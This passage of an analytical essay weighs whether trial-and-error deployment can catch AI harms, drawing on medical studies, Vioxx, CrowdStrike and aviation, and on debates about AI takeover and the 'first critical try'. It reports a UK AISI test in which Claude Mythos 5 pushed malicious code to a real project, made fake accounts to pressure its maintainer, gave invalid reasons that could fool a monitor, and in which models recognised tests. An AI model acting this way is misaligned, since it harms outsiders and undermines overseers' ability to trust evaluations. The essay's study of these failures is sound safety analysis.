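The Vanderbilt count is probably too low. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains that the researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT", so they could find a case only if a clinician had asked about AI and written down the answer. Three raters also had to judge from the notes whether a chatbot had made a patient worse.

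The researchers pointed out that 24 of the 28 cases (86 per cent) came after the release in May 2024 of GPT-4o, which became known for flattering its users. This timing is weak evidence that the model contributed, because ChatGPT was also growing fast. It had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and six times as many by the end of 2025, so probably about 85 per cent of its use during the study came after GPT-4o appeared. One would therefore expect about the same share of cases even if the new model had made no difference.

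Surveys can cover many more people, but it is hard to tell from them whether the AI use or the harm came first. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Daily users of AI had 29 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression, after adjusting for age, income, education and other differences. Allowing for social media use did not change the link between AI use and symptoms. Personal use was significantly associated with symptoms, but use for work or school was not. As Perlis and colleagues say, the results fit equally well with AI making people depressed and with depressed people turning to AI.

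Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who uses the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports a three-week trial in which ChatGPT and a purpose-built therapy chatbot both reduced depressive symptoms compared with no treatment.

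These trials make a large short-term harm to the average user unlikely, but they provide little evidence about rare crises. If half of the 183 people used the companion, that trial observed about five person-years of use. Detecting a 10 per cent rise in an illness that affects 1 in 10,000 people requires 16 million person-years. The trials were also too short to reveal a gradual effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people.

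The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, but added that systematic studies were lacking. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous said he had expected a wave of patients after the news stories but had not seen one. His experience counts against a large increase, but a clinic would not notice a rise of 10 per cent.

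### What drug regulators do

Drug regulators have dealt with diffuse harm for decades, and the case of the painkiller Vioxx shows that their methods can be effective but slow. Merck began selling Vioxx in the United States in May 1999. It turned out to cause heart attacks, but many of its users were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor could not tell from a single patient's heart attack whether Vioxx had caused it.

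In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found several times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with another painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The trial couldn't rule this out, because every patient took one of the two drugs.

The answer came from a trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib* (Bresalier et al., 2005) reports that 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event in 3,059 patient-years, against 26 patients on a placebo in 3,327. At those rates, the formula gives about 3,450 person-years in each group, close to what the trial had. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham et al., 2005) estimates that Vioxx had by then caused between 88,000 and 140,000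 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

So trial and error did correct the mistake, after five years and terrible harm. Researchers could detect the harm because they had a placebo group and the drug roughly doubled a fairly common risk. Both trials would probably have missed an effect one-tenth as large on a much rarer illness.

In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to build a system for finding such harms sooner. That system, Sentinel, searches insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of patients, without waiting for doctors to report a suspicion. It relies on prescriptions, which record who took which drug and when. For chatbots, the developer knows how much each person uses the product and the hospital knows who falls ill, but nobody routinely links the two. The product also changes every few months under the same name. A chatbot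 version of Sentinel would need a dated log of model versions and secure links between usage records and health records. Both look feasible, though the privacy problems are serious, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell an insurer.

### Faults that training makes harder to see

The harm from leaded petrol and Vioxx was hard to see, but neither product adapted to avoid detection. Wentworth argues that the way developers train AI can hide its faults. In his example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon stop their software from reporting errors. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and problems accumulate because nobody sees them.

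Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same weakness. People's ratings supply the reward, so training discourages the faults that raters notice but not those they systematically miss. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceitful, because a mistake that looks right earns a better rating than one that looks wrong.

Suppose a model has 80 visible faults and 20 hidden ones, and training removes every visible fault from view. If training repairs half of the 80 and disguises the other half, the model is left with 60 faults, all hidden. If it repairs nine-tenths of them, 28 remain. Both results improve on the original 100, and both leave no visible faults. A developer who counts only visible faults can't tell a good repair from a poor one, and has no visible failures left to learn from.

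The main question is therefore how often training disguises a fault instead of repairing it, and Wentworth offers an argument but no measurements. He considers the objection that organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time and yet survive. He answers that they often discover the problems only after a disaster, and that twentieth-century disasters were not big enough to wipe out humanity. That is a fair reply about extinction, but it concedes that the feedback loop often eventually works for smaller failures.

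Organizations can also give people an incentive to report mistakes. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misread an ambiguous approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines, and six weeks later a TWA flight hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US government responded with a confidential reporting scheme, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

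Near-miss reporting of this kind could encourage AI companies' staff to speak up. It has no exact equivalent for a model, because developers who train against every failure they find are again penalizing only the visible ones. They can reduce the problem by keeping some tests and monitors out of training as an independent check, much like a surprise audit that would have caught the programmers.

### Fewer attacks and more suspicion of tests

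The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has shown how hard it can be to tell a fixed fault from a hidden one. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organizations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

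Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run for the institute, using simulated responses so that nothing reached the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Anyone who tested the model only by asking it questions would have thought it much better behaved than it was.

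Mythos 5's written reasoning was also misleading. It often wrote that the maintainer was simulated and gave bad reasons, such as that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. The researchers looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and every one they found supported continuing the attack. They add that in a separate incident at Anthropic, a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the model's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

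To see how common the problem was, Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Among newer Claude models, the rate was 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also considered in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers therefore could not confidently say whether the lower rates meant that the newer models were better behaved or better at recognizing a test.

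Simple arithmetic limits how much of the improvement the second explanation can account for. If a newer model never attacked when it suspected a test, and otherwise attacked 60 per cent of the time, as Mythos 5 did, it would have to suspect a test in more than 98 per cent of runs to bring the overall rate down to 1 per cent. So unless the newer models recognized nearly every test, some of the improvement was real. Counting written suspicions can't settle how much, because a model may recognize a test without writing so in its reasoning. In Anthropic's own simulation of an earlier incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates Anthropic called concerning.

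A low score can mislead for other reasons too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but when it held back, its reasoning mainly mentioned practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack. A more capable model with the same inclinations might overcome those obstacles.

One answer is to build tests that models can't recognize. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for coding tasks in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. The models they studied could not reliably tell the test runs from real use. As models get better at spotting tests, evaluators will have to keep making them harder to recognize.

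Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers a check that doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's use of interpretability tools in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could try suppressing the signals and repeating the test. Wentworth's argument still applies, because a developer who trained a model to score well on the internal signals might teach it to hide those too.

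### Goals that trial and error cannot reach

The harms discussed so far, such as extra heart attacks, can be counted, even if counting them is difficult. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which Wentworth quotes at length, describes the deeper problem of goals that have no quick test of success. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work, but there is no such test for helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between improving people's reported satisfaction with life and helping them live well.

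Trial and error can still do some good when the measure is rough. If each option's measured score is its true value plus a random error, and the two vary equally, then on average half of the top-scoring option's apparent advantage is real. With 10 options, the top score overstates that option's true value by about 1.1 standard deviations, and with 1,000 options by about 2.3. Searching more options still leads to a better choice on average, but it also makes people overestimate that choice by more.

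Christiano worries that the errors will not be random. For example, a police force that learns to reduce complaints may discover that discouraging complaints works best. He expects people to notice such failures and patch the measures for a time, until the patching becomes too complicated for people to reason about and itself depends on trial and error. There may then be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

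Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and some public consent. If AI gradually takes over those roles, these institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes could reinforce one another, for example if companies that employ few people use their wealth to shape the law. This could happen without any AI seeking power or suddenly becoming much more capable. Each step can look sensible, since a business that replaces a slow department with a faster and cheaper AI has improved by its own measure.

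People can also lose the ability to check an AI system's work. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes failures that make errors harder to notice and correct. Someone who gets 500 good answers in a row may stop checking them, even though serious errors may be too rare to have appeared yet. An organization can keep a human reviewer but give that person too little time or authority to overrule the system. The essay presents a framework and no new data, so it doesn't show how common these failures are.

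The strongest reason to doubt gradual disempowerment is that many of its steps would be visible. Statistical offices already publish the share of national income that goes to workers, and governments know how much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would give people more time to react to such figures. If AI systems faithfully serve their users, users could also ask them for warnings and for help organizing a response.

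Kulveit and colleagues call for better measures of human influence. But a falling wage share serves as a warning only if someone with power treats it as a loss, and shareholders may see it as a gain. In their scenario, voters and workers would also have less leverage by the time the figures were alarming, so they would need to agree on limits while employers and governments still depend on them.

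## Errors shared by many systems

Societies usually run many trials at once. For example, ten hospitals may schedule operations in ten different ways. If one way turns out badly, most patients never experience it, and the other hospitals can learn from the mistake. A bandit learner has to run its trials one after another, so a society that runs them in parallel should learn faster.

That advantage depends on the trials being different. If all ten hospitals use the same AI model, or models trained on similar data with similar methods, they will tend to fail on the same cases. These correlated errors reduce what people learn from a given number of trials and also concentrate the losses.

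### Less information from the same number of trials

The correlation between two systems' errors, written ρ, is 0 if one system's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always fail on the same cases. Suppose a regulator averages the results of n systems, and each result has a variance of σ². If every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the average is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

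With m independent systems it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent trials:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent systems, or 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6). Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here. Pollsters have the same problem when they question ten people on one street. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling.

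The bandit learner that needed 47 separate trials to reject option B could get them in five rounds by testing ten independent systems in each round. If results within each round had a correlation of 0.6, it would need about 30 rounds.

### Larger losses at once

Correlation does not change the average number of failures. Suppose each of ten systems has a 10 per cent chance of failing seriously in any year. In 60 per cent of years a common cause determines whether all of them fail or none do, and in the other years each fails or survives independently. The correlation between any two systems' failures is then 0.6.

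| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 35% | 68% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 6% |

Regret is the same in both cases because it adds up losses, but ten failures in one day can do far more damage than ten spread over a decade. Nine hospitals can take in the patients of a tenth, but if all ten fail, the patients have nowhere to go. The correlated systems also have nearly twice as many years without failures, so they look safer most of the time, which may encourage people to depend on them more.

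The same problem affects safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a 2025 paper, compares a single safety technique that fails 1 per cent of the time with a set of techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If ten such techniques fail independently, all of them fail once in 10 billion times. But if their failures were correlated as in the table, all ten would fail 6 per cent of the time, and the single technique would be much safer.

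### Algorithmic monoculture

Research on this problem largely goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as many farmers may plant the same crop and lose it to a single disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

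In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second person on the same list. If it ranked the candidates itself, it could usually hire its own first choice. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it, yet leave both with worse employees on average than if neither had used it. This happens only when the algorithm's advantage is limited, since with a nearly perfect algorithm the firms would hire the two best people.

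The result matters for AI releases because each company may sensibly choose the best available model without considering what everyone loses when other companies choose the same one. The size of that loss depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2026 analysis of a different model of hiring, concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

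### How similar language models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another leaderboard, Helm. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies.

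Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who used language models to score real résumés and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of models, about 20 per cent got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, employers made the best hires when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

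Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance, so agreement alone proves little. The measure is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Their measure of similarity counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account each model's confidence. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

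One study found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. A judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 per cent of those from a more accurate Llama model. Developers who use one AI system to check another before release may therefore miss faults that the two systems share.

Later studies have calculated effective numbers directly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Kohli tested nine models on how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the two contradict each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.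 *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of copies of a single model.

| Study | Systems | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
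| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges, made from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same items are equivalent to four to six independent labellers, about twice the figure for the nine models. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately by different people often failed on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repetition with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which also shared many failures.

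The main challenge to these measurements is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), by Jo, Garg and Raghavan, two of whom had worked on the earlier papers. Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, much of the excess correlation in the leaderboard data disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they also showed that this adjustment can hide a real monoculture. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the affected questions look hard, and the adjustment attributes the shared failure to difficulty. For instance, OpenAI's models appeared almost independent when compared only with one another.

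For a society that learns by trial and error, how strongly the systems' errors are correlated matters more than why. If ten systems all fail on the same hard cases, none of them provides a successful example to learn from. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. Buying from different companies may help if the problem is a flaw in one company's training data, but not if no current model can solve the task.

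Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models that are less alike. They measured how much a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' ordinary writing, then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared failure and the least similar 0.086. Pairs that wrote less alike therefore tended to share fewer failures, but even the least similar pairs failed together more than chance would predict. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a group of them more reliable.

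Even a little variety among systems can be useful if people eventually find out which one was right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark study, tested 15 models. The best single model answered 90.5 per cent of questions correctly, and a majority vote only 84.3 per cent. Yet for 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote can't identify a correct answer that only one model gives, but a court ruling might, and then everyone could learn from it. Parallel trials are supposed to work this way, which again requires results that people can see.

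All these studies measure wrong answers, which may not predict how often dangerous behaviour coincides across models. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking simulations, the eight models' attack rates ranged from zero to 60 per cent, so models that share many exam mistakes may still behave very differently as agents. But agents can also fail together by coordinating, as they did before the Hugging Face intrusion, and a correlation between separate test answers does not measure that.

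### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update, meant to detect a new kind of attack, to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update was not an AI model, but its failure shows what can happen when millions of machines accept the same change at once.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new file that required the software to check a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike had tested this part of the software and had released several similar files without trouble. However, the tests and the earlier files all accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read it. None of the earlier successes could have revealed the fault, even though each seemed to be separate evidence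 that the system was safe.

According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the faulty update was live for 78 minutes, and more than eight million devices crashed. Because they all crashed for the same reason, people could have learned almost as much about the fault from the first few. Perfectly correlated trials provide only as much information as a single trial, however many there are. Apple and Linux computers were unaffected, so organizations that used a mix of systems kept some of their machines running.

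CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour. Its *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) explains that some computers still kept crashing before they could receive the good version. Their owners had to use a workaround. By 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online.

The company then corrected the number of inputs, made the software check that a value exists before reading it, and began testing every new file of this kind. It also began releasing each new file to successively larger groups of machines, waiting between stages to look for problems. Customers can now choose where and when to install such updates. Better tests make a shared fault less likely, and staged releases limit how many machines it can hit before someone notices.

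### Finding a fault once and fixing it everywhere

A shared fault also has an advantage, because one discovery can lead to a repair for everybody. Aviation depends on this. When a regulator finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive that legally requires every operator to correct it. If ten airlines each flew an unrelated design, the faults in each design would have to be discovered separately.

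Suppose ten companies each use an AI system for 100,000 hours a day, and a fault causes one failure per million hours. If all ten share the fault, the first failure comes after about a day. If the repair takes three more days, there are about four failures in total. If each company instead has a different fault with the same failure rate, each fault must cause a failure before its repair can start, and the total is about 13. Sharing a fault is better here because the failures come one at a time and the first one alerts all ten companies.

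This advantage disappears if the failures all come at once, as they did for CrowdStrike. Misuse of AI can also spread too quickly for one failure to serve as a warning. Someone who finds a way round a model's safeguards can publish it, and thousands of people may try it the same day on every product that uses the model.

The repair also has to work. In November 2018, nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the aircraft wrongly pushed its nose down. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346. Regulators then grounded the model, and it did not return to service in the United States until late 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. The directive had given every operator an inadequate remedy, but regulators could identify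 every aircraft, so they could at least ground them all.

Developers have similar control over AI models that run on their own servers, as OpenAI showed when it rolled back GPT-4o. A shared fault may then be easier to deal with than many separate ones, provided the developer notices it early and the rollback does not depend on the part that failed.

Nobody has this control over downloaded weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer can't recall them and may not know who has them. Some users will install a corrected version, but others will keep the old one because their products depend on it or because they want to exploit the fault. If users replace 90% of a million copies, 100,000 faulty ones remain. People can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, or build new models from it that have the same faults.

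Downloading a model's weights protects users from a bad central update, since a copy stays the same until its owner changes it. Users can also study the weights and repair some faults themselves. This helps organizations that have skilled staff and want their systems to be safe, but it doesn't stop people who want to misuse their copies.

A product can also go unrepaired because nobody maintains it. A small company might build a chatbot into a toy or a medical device and then go bankrupt. If the device runs its own copy of the model, the model's developer can publish a repair within hours, but no one is left to adapt, test and install it on the devices already sold.

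## Capability jumps and losses that cannot be undone

The CrowdStrike outage and the two 737 MAX crashes were disasters, but people could still find out what had gone wrong and try something better. Some critics of iterative deployment worry about failures after which that would be impossible. They make two objections, which people often confuse. The first is that the next AI system may fail in ways the last one could not, and the second is that a single failure may leave nobody able to correct it. Either can be true without the other. OpenAI's release checks had not covered GPT-4o's flattery, yet the company rolled the update back within days. In Russian roulette, the danger is well understood and the same on every turn, but a player who loses can't learn from it.

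### A small risk over many releases

If each release of a new AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of getting through 50 releases without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. If developers learn enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the risks add up to less than 2 per cent (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on), and the chance of avoiding such a loss stays near 98 per cent however many releases follow.

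However, each system is also more capable than the last, which may make it more dangerous. If extra capability multiplies the risk by g at each release, and learning multiplies it by l, the risk of the kth release is

1% × (g × l)^(k − 1)

If capability doubles the risk and learning halves it, g × l is 1 and the risk stays the same. If g × l is even slightly above or below 1, the difference compounds quickly.

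| Change in risk from one release to the next | Chance of surviving 50 releases |
|---|---|
| Halves | 98.0% |
| Falls by 5 per cent | 83.1% |
| Stays at 1 per cent | 60.5% |
| Rises by 5 per cent | 11.5% |

Advocates and critics of iterative deployment can both accept this table. They disagree about whether lessons reduce the risk faster than capability raises it, and nobody has measured either rate. The starting risk of 1 per cent is also only an illustration, but the figure of fifty releases is more realistic. A company that releases a model every two months would take more than eight years to make fifty releases, while five such companies together would take only 20 months.

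The bandit learner that needed 47 trials to reject option B lost about 9 units of reward doing so. If each trial had also carried a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the learner would have had a 38 per cent chance of being ruined before it could reject option B.

A run of releases without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. After 50 such releases, if the risk is constant, people could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk per release was below about 6 per cent. They would need 299 such releases to bring that limit down to 1 per cent. If the risk were 1 per cent, they would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many without a catastrophe. They therefore have to estimate the risk from other sources, such as smaller failures, laboratory experiments or theory.

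In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. People usually learn to manage a danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time. Bostrom argued that this can't work for existential risks, so societies have to foresee them and pay to prevent them before one happens.

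Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk because people have to act on what they know when they decide. The bomb's designers could rely on calculations because they understood the relevant physics fairly well, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a new AI model will do.

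Bostrom's argument rules out learning from the catastrophe itself. Most of the later debate about AI is about how much people can learn from smaller failures with the same cause, a question his argument leaves open.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that at some level of ability, an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone. He calls the first time people operate a system at that level the "first critical try". On his account, they have to get its alignment right on that try, because if they fail, nobody will be left to try again.

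Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but that information has to remain valid in much more dangerous conditions. A weak system can't realistically overpower its developers, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it could. A problem that developers suppressed in a weak system may come back in a strong one. Other problems, such as a system deliberately looking better behaved than it is, may not appear until the system is dangerous. Yudkowsky reasons that if deception appears at a typical point in the sequence of problems, about half of them will first appear after it, when developers can no longer trust what they see.

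Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, repeated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SuperSummary's study guide describes the book's core as a gap between "before" and "after": people must solve alignment before they create a superintelligence, because they will not be able to use trial and error afterwards. A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* adds that crossing the gap gradually makes no difference, since lessons from failures that people survive must still carry over to fatal ones. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven. That thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

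*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), a reply to the 2022 essay, accepts that the first critical try has to succeed. But Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often blurs this with a different claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot. For example, researchers can build small models that show particular alignment failures, and can try to meet standards for interpretability that they can't yet reach.

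Christiano thinks deception is one of the problems that researchers can study in advance. Solving it would let them observe the other problems in the ordinary way, and if they fail, they have already lost and the other problems hardly matter. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's estimate that half of the problems appear too late, provided researchers can tell whether they have solved deception. The UK AI Security Institute has had difficulty telling better-behaved models from models that recognised a test, which suggests that researchers can't yet tell reliably.

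Christiano also expects dangerous abilities to become visible early. Training rewards AI systems for impressive work, so it selects against systems that hide what they can do. Before anyone has a system that can design deadly nanotechnology, there will be one that can do something slightly less impressive. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research.

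But Christiano does not advocate simply releasing products and fixing them. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so "reality won't 'force us'" to solve it until it is too late. He has in mind experiments that researchers design to expose a flaw. Customers report the flaws that bother them, but a model with dangerous goals might be very pleasant to work with.

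### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky answered replies of this kind in May 2026, in a piece on artificial superintelligence (ASI) titled *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026). He says he never denied that people learn from earlier systems. He asks whether they learn enough, and most of his evidence comes from other fields where people had only one attempt.

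NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992. Its engineers had experience with earlier probes and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. They lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

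The Viking 1 lander shows how a single mistake can remove the means of correcting it. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent a software update to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Rolling back an AI model also depends on working equipment and on people having control of that equipment. An AI system that could interfere with either would make a rollback harder, a problem the Viking engineers did not face.

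These examples show that careful people can learn a great deal and still fail, but they don't show how often. Joe Carlsmith gives a contrary example in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*: the moon landing, which succeeded at the first attempt because people had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. Yudkowsky's example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940, can support either side because the German plan also had only one chance and it worked, as a comment under *Irretrievability* points out. Another comment there calls the dispute quantitative, a matter of how much lessons from weak systems help with strong ones, but we can't measure that from historical analogies.

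Developers might learn a lot from earlier experiments and still miss a fatal problem. Suppose a dangerous system has 20 possible alignment problems, each fatal if left in place, and earlier experiments give developers a 95 per cent chance of finding and repairing each one. They will repair 19 on average, but if the problems are independent, they have only a 36 per cent chance of repairing all 20. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, they would need a 99.7 per cent chance of repairing each problem. However, if all 20 problems came from one badly learned goal, correcting that goal might remove all of them, and the overall chance would be close to 95 per cent.

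*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth's essay on hidden failures, makes a rough estimate of this sort. It imagines a very cautious team working with an AI of roughly genius level that mostly accepts correction. It puts the chance of doom at 25 per cent from a capability jump, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from confusion about what the team should be aiming at. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3) gives about an 11 per cent chance of success. Capability jumps are the smallest of the three risks, so even perfectly smooth progress would raise that chance only to 15 per cent. The post presents these figures as thinking aloud, and Wentworth, who expects training to hide faults, is more pessimistic.

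Carlsmith suggests aiming to avoid a critical try altogether, meaning a situation in which AI systems could take over if they tried. He separates four cases. In the first, one system could take over alone. In the second, several could do it by coordinating. In the third and fourth, several could do it without coordinating if they all sought power within a short or a long period, respectively. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent the first case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. But if they rely on other AI systems for security and oversight to do this, those systems might be able to take over together. It would then matter whether the systems can communicate and whether they share the same faults.

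Yudkowsky objects that a plan to have AI systems restrain one another can itself be tried only once. That is true if the plan fails completely, but people could still learn from a partial failure, such as one system escaping and the others helping to stop it. Carlsmith's approach is therefore useful even if it doesn't remove the critical try, because it could make more of the earlier failures survivable.

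### How smooth progress has been

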